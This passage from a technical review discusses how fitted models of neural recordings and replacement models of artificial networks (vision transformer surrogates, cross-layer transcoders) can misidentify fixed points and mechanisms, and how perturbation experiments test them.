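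Activity may also not vary along some directions, which leaves the dynamics along them undetermined, as Ulusarslan and colleagues showed for linear systems. In an example from *Identifying Neural Source Dynamics from Unknown Local Interventions* (2026), the average activity stays in one source and halves at each step, so two other sources are never excited. Residuals usually spread over more directions than the average does, but the slope will still be poorly determined along any direction with very little noise.

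Which trials are averaged also matters. If trials with the same stimulus can end on either side of a double well, the average over all of them lies between the wells, and the regression falsely suggests a line attractor, much as the linear fit to both wells did.

Averaging the trials for each choice separately avoids this but introduces a smaller error. Among trials that end on the right, those far to the left at a given moment must still receive a push to the right, so deviations from the average appear to shrink. Near the midpoint, one second before the choice, a perfect integrator would seem to leak with a time constant of about 1.6 seconds. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by simulating trials from a perfect integrator and analysing them in the same way as the real ones.

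### Two accounts of the prefrontal cortex

Residuals are no use if the neurons were recorded at different times. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) reanalysed a well-known dataset with this limitation. Two monkeys watched coloured moving dots for 750 milliseconds, and a cue indicated whether to report the colour or the motion. The recordings came from the prefrontal cortex, and the question was how this area uses one kind of evidence and discards the other.

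Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted linear models of the form

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B_m u_m(t) + B_c u_c(t),

where u_m and u_c are motion and colour inputs that the fit infers from the data. In the recurrent account, A changes with the cue and the inputs stay the same. In the input account, A stays the same and the cue changes B_m and B_c, which determine the strength and direction of the inputs. Both used a penalty that favoured weak inputs.

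The two accounts predicted left-out conditions about equally well. A model in which the cue could change neither A nor the inputs did much worse, so the data did rule that model out. A more flexible model that could also capture nonlinear dynamics did little or no better than the linear ones, so it is unlikely that the two accounts tied because both fitted badly. For the monkey analysed in most detail, the input account needed only modest changes, with motion input 38% weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and colour input 22% weaker.

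The two accounts roughly agree on the slowest direction. Over 100 fits of each, the largest eigenvalue averaged 0.98 in the input account, a time constant of 2.5 seconds. In the recurrent account, it averaged 0.96 for motion trials and 0.99 for colour trials, or 1.2 and 5 seconds. All of these are longer than a trial, as a line attractor would require. But the eigenvalue varied between fits with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03, enough to change a time constant of 2.5 seconds to about one second or to no decay at all. The estimates are also not independent, since both accounts assume linear dynamics and weak inputs and use the same averages.

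The two accounts disagree about what happens away from that direction. A small push in a random direction decays in the input account, but in the recurrent account it grows first, because the connections are strongly non-normal. The input account also has more slow directions, with 55% of its eigenvalues having time constants above 224 milliseconds, compared with 35% and 41% in the two contexts of the recurrent account. Neither account matches a simple line attractor, which has only one slow direction.

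Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both accounts to a network trained on the same task, whose inputs they knew did not change with the cue. The input account was therefore wrong for this network, but it fitted as well as the recurrent one. Its fit did have warning signs, including a very large number of latent dimensions and extreme amplification. Neither account showed these signs when fitted to the monkey data, so they gave no reason to prefer one over the other. A third model, in which the cue could change both A and the inputs, fitted equally well and had intermediate dynamics. The real circuit could therefore lie anywhere between the two accounts. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues suggest finding out where by using residuals from neurons recorded together or by stimulating the circuit.

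### Measuring some of the inputs

Experimenters know at least one input, the stimulus, and can vary it at random. The rats in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* heard 1.3-second trains of randomly timed sounds, about 40 per second. Each sound came from the left or right and had a high or low pitch. Depending on the context, the rats had to report which side or which pitch had occurred more often. Because the experimenters knew when each sound occurred, they could use regression to estimate the average neural response to one sound, much as the residual regression follows a spontaneous deviation.

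If the circuit has a line attractor, a sound that pushes the activity by a vector i eventually moves it along the line by s · i, where the selection vector s depends on the recurrent dynamics. A sound must have a larger effect when it is relevant. The change in its effect between contexts is

s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī,

where Δ is the difference between contexts and a bar is the average over them. The first term describes a change in the input and the second a change in the recurrent dynamics. The study built networks with many different mixtures of these changes, and all of them produced average trajectories that resembled the recordings.

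The responses to single sounds were more informative. An input change along the line has an immediate effect, while a change in the recurrent dynamics takes effect gradually. The seven recorded rats ranged between these patterns, and the neural measurements predicted when in a trial the sounds most influenced each rat's choices. But an input change that points away from the line also takes effect gradually, so the study could not distinguish it from a change in the recurrent dynamics. The analysis also assumes a line attractor, so it provides limited evidence about whether one exists.

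Leaving a known stimulus out of the model is even riskier. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish circuit whose activity decays to rest without sensory drive. While the drive continues, a baseline that predicts unchanged activity reflects the average level the drive maintains. A latent model fitted without the stimulus could easily represent this level as a stable fixed point of the circuit.

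*BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) includes measured inputs in a nonlinear model of neural activity and behaviour. It trains two recurrent networks together. A predictor updates its estimate of the latent state each time new neural data arrive, and a generator carries that estimate forwards using only the inputs. Training on forecasts several steps ahead forces the generator to learn dynamics that can forecast without new neural data.

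This separation matters for fixed points, because the predictor's rule is not the circuit's rule. In the earlier example with a factor of 0.95 and noise variance of a quarter, the best linear predictor is

new estimate = 0.53 × old estimate + 0.42 × measurement.

The factor 0.53 is small because the predictor replaces part of its old estimate with the measurement. Analysing this recursion as though it were the circuit would give a time constant of 16 milliseconds instead of 195. The search for fixed points should therefore use the generator's rule.

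Vahidi and colleagues tested BRAID on three kinds of simulated system, with ten random examples of each. BRAID recovered the eigenvalues of each system's own dynamics more accurately than linear models given the input, and more accurately than DPAD, a nonlinear model not given the input. The simulated states had linear dynamics, and the nonlinearity was elsewhere in the system, so the test covers time constants and rotation but not whether BRAID finds the right number of separate fixed points.

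They then applied BRAID to recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey reaching for a series of targets, with the target's position as the measured input. With 16 latent variables, the correlation between forecast and actual behaviour 200 milliseconds ahead was 0.80 for BRAID and 0.67 for DPAD. For neural activity, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.21. These gains do not show that BRAID's fixed points are more accurate. BRAID receives the target's position throughout the forecast period, so it can predict movements to a new target whose position DPAD does not receive. DPAD is also trained only on predictions one step ahead, which puts it at a further disadvantage.

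Vahidi and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured inputs can still influence the dynamics BRAID learns. They add that inferring those inputs from the recording adds no information and only divides the measured signals according to assumptions. The measured input is also incomplete here, because the target's position reaches the motor cortex through other brain areas. If one of those areas stores the target's position after the target disappears, a model that receives only the target's position as input will attribute that memory to the motor cortex.

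## Perturbing the recorded system

Experimenters can stimulate or silence neurons and watch how the activity recovers. Ideally, the perturbation changes the circuit's state but not its other inputs, so the recovery depends only on the circuit's own dynamics. A perturbation can also move activity to states it would never reach undisturbed, where an ordinary recording provides no data to constrain the fitted model. For example, the linear rule fitted to data from the right-hand well predicts that activity pushed to −0.5 will return to 1, so a trial that settled at −1 would refute it.

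### What each mechanism predicts

Suppose activity changes slowly along one direction, and the fitted model has a line attractor along that direction. At least four kinds of circuit could produce such a recording, and they respond differently to a brief perturbation. In the table, τ is the time constant of a single unit.

| Circuit | Push along the slow direction | Push away from it |
|---|---|---|
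| Line attractor | Activity keeps the new value, and a second push adds to the first | Activity returns to the line within about τ |
| Stable point that a slow input moves | Activity returns to its old course within about τ | The same |
| Double well | Activity returns after a small push and switches wells after a large one | Activity returns within about τ |
| Feedforward chain | The effect lasts for anything from τ to the length of the chain, depending on which stages the push reaches | The same |

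Pushing activity along the line distinguishes a line attractor from a stable point. Pushing it away from the line is a weak test, because activity returns quickly in both cases.

The chain is harder to rule out. Take a chain of D stages in which each stage drives only the next, and set τ to 1. If a push raises the last stage alone by 1, the effect on that stage is e^(−t), which soon vanishes. If the push raises every stage by 1, the effect on the last stage is

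e^(−t)(1 + t + t²/2! + … + t^(D−1)/(D−1)!),

which stays close to 1 until t approaches D. With 500 stages, it is still above 0.999 after 400τ. An experimenter who pushed the whole chain and watched only its last stage would therefore see what looks like a line attractor. Recording the other stages would give the chain away, because the first half of it has fallen silent by about 300τ, whereas a line attractor keeps the same pattern of activity.

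Qian and colleagues found false line attractors in the models they fitted to such chains. They call direct perturbation the obvious candidate for a conclusive test, but leave open how precisely it must target the neurons. Perturbing only the last stage would distinguish a chain from a line attractor, but perturbing all the stages would not.

### The line attractor for aggression

In one case, researchers found a line attractor in a fitted model and then tested it on single neurons. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, analysed calcium imaging from six male mice that met other mice. They imaged neurons in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, where stimulation can make a mouse attack. They fitted a model that switches between several linear rules and chose the smallest version that captured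 90% of the variance, which had three or four rules and seven or eight latent variables.

One latent variable had a time constant of more than 100 seconds under the rule active during attacks. The variable was low while a mouse sniffed an intruder, higher during mounting, and highest during attacks. Across 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more time attacking (r² = 0.77).

Choosing the smallest adequate model favours attractors, as the chain showed. Nair and colleagues also took a line attractor score above zero as evidence of a line attractor, but the score is defined so that it cannot be negative. Better evidence comes from the medial preoptic area, a nearby region where the same analysis gave scores close to zero, so the method evidently doesn't find a line attractor everywhere.

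The study included a natural perturbation. When the experimenters removed one intruder and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds later, activity jumped away from the line and then returned to nearly the same point. A stable point held in place by a slow signal from elsewhere in the brain would also explain this. Nair and colleagues wrote that a definitive test would require perturbing the neurons.

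Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) carried out that test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Stimulating chosen neurons requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting, but many of these neurons also respond when a mouse watches others fight. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow variable were the same for watching and fighting. The team then fitted the model to recordings from nine head-fixed mice as they watched a fight, and again found a slow variable, x₁, and a faster one, x₂.

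After removing the other mice, they used patterned light to excite five chosen neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart:

- Exciting the neurons with the largest weights on x₁, in eight mice, raised x₁ further with each pulse. It decayed slowly between pulses and did not get back to its starting level.
- Exciting x₂ neurons, in seven mice, raised x₂ briefly, and it returned to its starting level before the next pulse.
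- Exciting x₂ neurons after x₁ neurons pushed activity off the line. It then returned to the point that the x₁ pulses had reached, not to where it had been before them.
- Exciting randomly selected neurons with no weight on either variable moved neither.

These results are strong evidence against a fast circuit that merely follows a slow input, since activity in such a circuit would have fallen back after every pulse. The x₂ neurons also serve as a control, because their activity should have persisted too if a slow calcium indicator had caused the persistence in x₁.

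Activity also persisted in x₁ neurons that were not stimulated. These neurons accumulated the pulses even when Vinograd and colleagues excluded all cells within 50 micrometres of a target. The researchers then stimulated one x₁ neuron at a time. In about 36% of the pairs of x₁ neurons, the effect of one on the other was larger than the largest effect of any x₁ neuron on an x₂ neuron.

Across eight mice, those with longer fitted time constants while watching a fight also tended to have larger responses in unstimulated x₁ neurons after the third pulse (r² = 0.87). With so few mice, the 95% confidence interval for r² runs from about 0.44 to 0.98. Vinograd and colleagues treat the response as a measure of connection strength, but they calculated it as the area under the activity curve, which also grows when activity decays more slowly. The correlation therefore supports the model's ranking of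 the mice's time constants more than it supports the claim that stronger connections caused the longer ones.

The tests also showed a limit of the linear rule, because x₁ stopped accumulating after the third pulse. Leakage alone would not stop it so soon, since with a time constant of 100 seconds a fourth pulse should still raise the peak by about 22%. Vinograd and colleagues conclude that the line occupies only part of the state space, although the stimulated cells may also have become less responsive.

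In the team's network simulations, synapses with a time constant of about 20 seconds could reproduce the slow decay at the measured density of connections, but fast synapses could not. The team suggests that neuropeptides or similar chemical signals act this slowly. If single steps last 20 seconds, a chain of only three to ten stages could hold activity for the 50 to 200 seconds observed, so the stimulation experiment does not clearly exclude a short chain. It also does not show that the memory is stored entirely within the hypothalamus, because the stimulated neurons could excite another area that excites them in return. The speed at which x₁ rose during a fight was unrelated to the responses to stimulation (r² = 0.01), which suggests that outside input drives the rise even if the local circuit helps to maintain the level.

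*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) reports a slow variable in the same region during mating in female mice. Researchers briefly inhibited the region in freely behaving mice when activity was at different positions along the fitted line. Each time, activity left the line and returned to its nearest fixed point. A model refitted without data from the stimulation or the following 20 seconds still predicted the recovery. This is a fair test of the flow field around the line, but it is less decisive than the x₁ pulses, because activity held in place by an outside input would also return after a push away from the line.

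### Stimulating the motor cortex

Activity can vary strongly in a direction where pushes have no lasting effect. Take two units that follow

dx₁/dt = −0.01x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 0.99x₁.

Undisturbed activity soon reaches the line x₁ = x₂ and then decays along it with a time constant of 100. A model with one latent variable fits this perfectly. If we add 1 to x₂ alone, projecting this push onto the line gives a change of 0.5 in each unit, so the model predicts a disturbance that lasts about 100 time units. In the circuit, the disturbance is gone after a few time units because x₂ does not affect x₁, though a push to x₁ would have lasted much longer.

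O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, found a mismatch of this kind in two monkeys reaching for targets. They used light to excite neurons in the motor and premotor cortex for 200 milliseconds. The light shifted activity further than the largest distance between any two states in normal reaching. More of this shift than expected by chance was in the directions where activity normally varies most. But the shift decayed quickly, and the reaches did not change.

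A linear latent model fitted to unstimulated trials wrongly predicted a slow recovery. When the team also fitted it to stimulated trials, it reproduced the actual fast recovery, but only for the stimulation pattern in the data. When the sizes of the perturbation were shuffled among the neurons, the model predicted a slow recovery again.

A different model predicted the fast recovery without being fitted to any stimulated trials. It has 1,500 to 2,500 units, each either excitatory or inhibitory, and its task dynamics occupy a subspace with a hundredth as many dimensions as there are units. O'Shea and colleagues required that activity outside this subspace not influence activity inside it. Qian and colleagues describe the successful models as low-rank. Low-rank networks always meet this requirement, but other networks can meet it too. The model reconstructed held-out unstimulated trials about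 as well as the linear latent model did, so comparing reconstructions would not have shown which model to trust.

The model could also explain the fast recovery. Stimulating excitatory units first raises the activity of both excitatory and inhibitory units, whose effects then largely cancel. A random push to a network of this kind has only about a tenth (√(1/100)) of its length in the subspace where effects last.

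Fast recovery could also mean that other brain areas force the motor cortex to follow a fixed path, in which case every perturbation would fade quickly. To test this, O'Shea and colleagues applied electrical stimulation in two other monkeys. In some sessions, the current drew activity from different reaches towards a common state, and the effect lasted for hundreds of milliseconds. The model, again fitted only to unstimulated trials, predicted how this effect would evolve over the next 200 milliseconds. In most datasets the predictions correlated strongly with the recordings, and they were better than predictions from scrambled dynamics.

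This is good evidence that the fitted flow field holds at states far from normal activity. But the score was a correlation, so it would not reveal an error in the overall size of the response. O'Shea and colleagues also think the dynamics probably involve the thalamus, which has strong connections to and from the motor cortex.

A model that fits well can fail under perturbation even when every neuron is recorded. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) simulated circuits of 500 neurons in two areas and fitted networks to recordings of all 500. Standard recurrent networks fitted undisturbed trials slightly better than networks with biological constraints. The team then stimulated or silenced one area and measured how often the other still responded. The standard networks mispredicted the change by 48.5 percentage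 points on average, compared with 7 for the constrained networks.

Most of the improvement came from two constraints, Dale's law and a rule that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area. The constrained networks' advantage was much smaller in mice, where the experimenters silenced areas of the cortex during a task. The average error in the predicted change in licking was 21 percentage points for standard networks and 16 for constrained ones.

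### Fitting models to stimulated activity

Researchers can also include responses to stimulation in the data they fit. Tolle and colleagues, who proved the identifiability theorems for such data, tried this on simulations of the three rival accounts of a decision: a point attractor, a line attractor and a double well. The double well followed

dx₁/dt = −0.6x₁³ + 2x₁ + 0.1,

which has stable points at about −1.80 and 1.85 and an unstable one at −0.05. For each system, they simulated 40 trials of 20 seconds with about 600 pulses in total. The pulses replaced a variable's own dynamics instead of adding to them, and their amplitudes ranged from −3 to 3, enough to reach both wells.

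A linear model recovered the point attractor and the line attractor but merged the two wells of the double-well system into a single fixed point. A nonlinear model recovered all three flow fields. The published flow fields come from the best of ten training runs, which the team selected by comparing each run's Jacobians with the true ones. That selection would be impossible for a real circuit, because its true Jacobians are unknown. However, the nonlinear model was also more accurate than the linear one on the double well across all ten runs.

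In another simulation, the true system was the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a neuron, which oscillates around an unstable fixed point. The linear model instead spiraled into a stable fixed point. More pulses would not correct this error or the merged wells, because no linear model can reproduce either system's dynamics.

Tolle and colleagues then predicted responses in two sets of recordings. Their main test was the rollout, in which the model infers a starting state from activity before the stimulation and then runs without further recordings. The first set came from 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of one macaque and included 12 stimulation sites and 685 stimulated trials. The nonlinear model's advantage was largest in rollouts of stimulated trials.

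The second set came from 99 electrode contacts in the brain of one person with epilepsy. For stimulation sites in the training data, the linear and nonlinear models reconstructed held-out trials equally well, but the nonlinear model had better rollouts. For one site left out of training, the correlation between rollout and recording was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. Tolle and colleagues call this test a proof of concept because it used ten trials and the site was only 3.5 millimetres from one in the training data. These results favour nonlinear dynamics, but they do not establish which fixed points either brain has.

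In the simulations, the nonlinear model recovered the latent activity of the double well hardly better than chance without pulses, and nearly perfectly with about 600. For a fixed number of pulses, varying their strength helped most, and irregular timing also helped. The double well dx/dt = x − x³ shows why strength matters. From the stable point at 1, the state always returns to 1 after a push of −0.8, however often the experimenter repeats it, and only a push beyond −1 moves it into the other well.

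Rollout accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the inferred latent activity, while reconstruction accuracy stayed near its maximum even when that activity was wrong. Rollouts of stimulated trials are therefore a better check than reconstruction when the true latent states are unknown.

Real stimulation rarely matches the theory's assumption that a pulse overrides a variable's own past. An electric current is more likely to add to existing activity. In further simulations, the method still worked when the assumption was violated to some degree, but Tolle and colleagues warn that accuracy may suffer. Many existing datasets were also collected by stimulating a few sites at one strength and at regular intervals, which is close to the protocol that performed worst.

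### How stimulation can mislead

Eigenvalues describe small deviations from a fixed point, so measuring them requires pushes that keep activity close to it. Finding the edge of a basin requires larger pushes, which may drive activity into states that the circuit never otherwise reaches. The light pulses in the motor cortex drove activity beyond its normal range. In the hypothalamus, Vinograd and colleagues checked that the stimulated x₁ neurons were about as active as when the mouse had watched a fight, which makes their result more relevant to natural behaviour.

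Electrical stimulation can also spread beyond its target, because the current excites nearby axons, including some from other areas, and spikes can travel backwards along them. Even a well-confined perturbation doesn't show which neurons restore the activity afterwards. In the mouse premotor cortex, activity that encodes a planned movement recovers after experimenters silence one hemisphere, but not after they silence both. A model fitted to one hemisphere could predict this recovery correctly while attributing it to the wrong neurons.

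Finally, a push may miss the intended latent direction. Many patterns of activity across neurons can correspond to the same latent state, so Qian and colleagues point out that there may be no unique way to convert a latent push into a pattern of stimulation. Choosing the neurons with the largest readout weights is not always enough. In the two-unit example, both units have the same weight, but only a push to x₁ lasts. If the pulses to x₁ neurons in the hypothalamus had died away, the experimenters might have chosen the wrong cells. A failure would therefore have been weaker evidence against a line attractor than their success was for one.

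Feedback during the experiment could reduce this problem. In *Control of cortical population activity with patterned microstimulation*, Barzon, De and colleagues (2026) introduce a system that learns from data to control cortical activity in real time, without a detailed model of the circuit. A simpler safeguard is to measure the state the perturbation produced and start the model's prediction there, as O'Shea and colleagues did after electrical stimulation. The prediction then doesn't depend on assumptions about which neurons the current reached, but it still requires a reliable estimate of the state from the few milliseconds of spikes around the end of the pulse.

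## Replacement models of artificial networks

Researchers often study an artificial network by fitting a simpler model, called a replacement model, to its activity and analyzing that model instead. They would like to conclude that a fixed point or mechanism found in the replacement model also exists in the original network.

Two of the five sources of error disappear in artificial networks, because a computer can save the activity of every unit and every input. The other three remain, but researchers can check a suspicious fixed point in the original network. They can start a search there from the corresponding state, under the same input, and if it ends nearby, they can compare the eigenvalues too.

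### Reduced models of recurrent networks

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* replaces trained networks of 100 or 256 units with polynomial equations in one or two variables. It uses spectral submanifolds, which are curves or surfaces that start out along chosen directions at a fixed point. Activity on such a surface stays on it, and in these networks nearby activity quickly converges to it. The surface can extend far beyond the region where a linear approximation holds, so it can contain other fixed points. The fitting has four steps:

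1. Hold the input constant and find a fixed point of the full network numerically.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues there, and keep the directions that grow or decay most slowly, provided a clear gap separates them from the rest.
3. Run the network from various starting states and fit a surface to the trajectories. If η is the position along the kept directions, the surface gives each unit's activity as a polynomial in η.
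4. Fit a polynomial rule for dη/dt to the same trajectories. The zeros of this rule are the reduced model's fixed points.

The fixed point from the first step is at η = 0, and the polynomial has no constant term, so the reduced model always contains it. Only the other features test the method:

| Trained network | Variables in the reduced model | What the reduced model shows | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
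| Choice between two options, 100 units | 1 | A stable fixed point on each side of the unstable one | Has both |
| Sine-wave generator, 100 units | 2 | A limit cycle at 1.92 hertz | Oscillates at 1.91 hertz |
| Memory for a direction, 256 units | 2 | A stable fixed point and a saddle, joined in a ring | Has the stable point and, it appears, the saddle |

The match for the choice network is good, but activity settles at both stable points, so the fit had data near both. Before the stimulus arrives, the full network has three stable fixed points, one near the starting state and one for each choice. The reduced model for this period starts from the first, and the trajectories never enter the basins of the other two. The researchers knew about the other two points only because they could search the full network.

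They also reinterpret this network's line attractor. Without a stimulus, the apparent line of slow points is the slowest path into a single stable fixed point. With a strong stimulus, the same region contains an unstable point that separates the two choices. Between these extremes, fixed points appear or vanish in pairs four times within a narrow range of stimulus strengths. The researchers therefore had to fit separate polynomial models rather than one for the whole range.

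The error in the predicted trajectories was about 0.5 for the sine-wave generator, compared with 0.03 for the choice network. Part of the larger error could come from timing, since a frequency difference of 0.01 hertz puts the model a tenth of a cycle out of phase after ten seconds. The model has the right attractor despite fitting the trajectories poorly, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

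The memory network was supposed to have a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The reduced model has only two fixed points on the ring, a saddle and a stable point, and two paths around the ring lead from the first to the second. Near the stable point, activity returns to the ring about 100 times faster than it drifts along the ring. Stored directions drift, as in the networks that Ságodi and colleagues trained, and here almost all of them end at the same value. According to the paper, deviations from the saddle grow along one dimension and decay along N − 1 others, where N is the number of units, which implies that the full network has the saddle too.

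The method needs the approximate location of a fixed point to start. This location is easy to obtain for an artificial network, but researchers analyzing brain recordings are usually trying to establish that a fixed point exists.

### Recurrent surrogates of vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. These tokens and a few extra ones, including a "cls" token that gathers information about the whole image, pass through a series of blocks. Each block normally has its own weights, so the network does not apply a single rule repeatedly, and the ordinary definition of a fixed point does not fit it.

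Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested whether a few repeated blocks could replace the distinct blocks of a vision transformer. They fitted a recurrent model called Raptor to the activations of a 12-block version of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer. One version of Raptor has three blocks, applied seven, three and two times respectively. It learned to reproduce DINOv2's tokens after every layer. A classifier using Raptor's final tokens correctly identified 83.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 84.5% for DINOv2.

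A model can fit individual steps well and still fail when it runs on its own predictions. When Jacobs and colleagues trained each block only to predict the next layer from the correct previous one, accuracy was 3.9%. It rose to 72.7% when they also trained the blocks on their own predictions. In a free run, each block receives errors from earlier steps, which one-step training never includes.

Raptor's success doesn't show that training gave DINOv2 a recurrent structure. In smaller experiments, Raptor reproduced the activations of untrained transformers even better than those of trained ones, so part of the repetition comes from the architecture. Replacing layers within DINOv2 itself is a more informative test. Each Raptor block imitates a group of layers, called a phase. Replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, while using one from a different phase made accuracy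 collapse.

Jacobs and colleagues also report "directional fixed points", but these come from the activations of an original network, by default the larger DINOv2-Giant, and not from a search of Raptor. The length of the tokens keeps growing with depth, so they looked only at direction. They measured

γ(l) = x̂(l) · x̂(L),

where x̂(l) is a token's direction after layer l and L is the last layer. The curve rises and levels off near 1, which they take as a sign that the direction settles.

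This is weak evidence, because γ must equal 1 at the last layer, where it compares a direction with itself. A token that turned steadily by 2 degrees per layer would have a γ of 0.985 five layers before the end, and its curve would also level off. The turning speed is a better measure. The cls token turns sharply in the late layers, which one would not expect near a fixed point.

They also disturbed tokens and found that, on average, the tokens' directions moved back towards the undisturbed path. This can happen without any correction if the tokens grow longer. Suppose a token has length 10, and a disturbance of length 1 at right angles to it changes its direction by 5.7 degrees. If the token grows to length 100 and the disturbance stays the same size, the angle falls to 0.6 degrees. The disturbance could easily persist because each block adds its output to the existing token. Measuring the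 disturbance's absolute size as well as its angle would distinguish the two explanations.

Jacobs and colleagues fitted a linear rule to the sequence of layers and found eigenvalues just inside the unit circle, which suggests slow convergence. But they scaled every state to length 1 before fitting, and they note that this explains why no eigenvalue lies outside the circle.

Raptor would allow a more direct search for fixed points, because each of its blocks can run for any number of steps. However, each block receives the number of the layer it is imitating, so its rule changes from step to step and a fixed point at one step may not be one at the next. The last block of the three-block version also learned only two steps, so running it longer would be extrapolation.

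Some vision transformers apply one rule repeatedly. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) studies a network that uses the same block at every layer. Researchers could search that block for fixed points without fitting a surrogate.

### Replacing part of a language model

Many replacement models in interpretability are feedforward. Activity passes through each layer once, so these models have no fixed points over time, and basins and time constants don't apply to them. A language model does take each word it writes as new input, but these replacement models describe only the calculation of one word or part of a word. As with recurrent models, though, a replacement model can imitate the original network well without using the same mechanism.

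In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a replacement model for a language model. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer usually has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The researchers replaced the MLPs because their individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts.

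The replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, consists of millions of units called features, of which only a few are active at a time. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error in the MLP outputs plus a penalty for each active feature,

λ tanh(c‖W‖a),

where a is the feature's activity, ‖W‖ is the overall size of its output weights across all layers, and λ and c are constants.

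For an 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts were relatively hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

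A "local replacement model", built to study a single prompt, matches the original model exactly on that prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and the normalisation of the residual stream at their original values, and adds the part of each MLP output that the transcoder missed as a constant error term. An attribution graph then shows how strongly the active features and error terms affect one another and the output.

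The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder whose features always output zero would also match once the error terms were added. In the one-bit memory, the inferred input û likewise compensated for a wrong rule. A better measure is the share of the output that the graph traces back to the prompt. In one example, that share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. In another, a disguised request for malware, nearly everything on the disguised words was an error term, so the graph could not be used to explain why the model refused.

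### Perturbing the original network

An attribution graph predicts the effect of suppressing a feature. Ameisen and colleagues test this prediction by changing the feature's contribution in the original network and running the remaining layers.

A graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 showed one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The approximate size stayed the same, but the last digit became what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment therefore supports the separation into two paths, but not this simple account of how the model computes the last digit.

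They also suppressed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects. In a more demanding test, they disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes in activity. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 leaves at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the squared change unexplained, however well the sizes match, so most of the early error was in direction. The discrepancies grew over later layers, and the predicted sizes could become very inaccurate.

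Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better but predicted the effects of disturbances slightly less well. Choosing a transcoder by reconstruction alone could therefore favour a less accurate mechanism, as it could with the models fitted to neural recordings.

These tests held attention patterns fixed in both models, so they did not measure how a disturbance changes where the model attends. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also typically chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, which made the graph easier to confirm.

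### Correct outputs from the wrong mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example of how a transcoder can go wrong. The original network outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two units per input:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns almost exactly the original units.

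Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical. In this repeated example, called p, the first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises p and outputs p, of the form

p × ReLU(λp·x − b),

where λ and b are learned numbers. It also changed the separate features for the first three inputs so that they stayed off when p occurred. The original network has no special treatment of p, so this memory belongs only to the transcoder.

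With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the transcoder can give the right output for the wrong reason. At p, the memorised feature has activity 3 − 2 = 1 and correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three positions. If the first input is lowered to 0.9, the original network outputs 0.9, 1 and 1. The memorised feature then has activity 0.9, so the transcoder outputs 0.9 in all three positions if the separate features stay off. The two models have the same outputs at p but different Jacobians, because each of these outputs depends only on its own input in the original network but on all three inputs in the transcoder.

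The memorised feature appears because the transcoder needs only one active feature for p instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah found that whether the feature appeared depended on the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. In fits to neural recordings, a preference for few latent variables can likewise favour a line attractor over a long chain.

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian as well as its outputs. Calculating the whole Jacobian would take a lot of computation, so the training compares how the two models respond to small changes in random directions. This training removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and warns that a transcoder could meet the training objective in unintended ways. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable,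 because in a real network some of it probably reflects interference between features that share units.

Olah also points out that a transcoder has few ways to go wrong if it must predict the original's activity after every step. A cross-layer transcoder has more, because one early feature can write directly to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, uses a small network of logical operations to show that such a transcoder can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations.

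A network that checks whether three inputs are all on shows how this can happen. Each input is 0 or 1, and the network works in two steps:

m = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = ReLU(m + c − 1).

A faithful transcoder has one feature for each step, and both are active when all three inputs are 1. But two features in the first layer can do the whole job:

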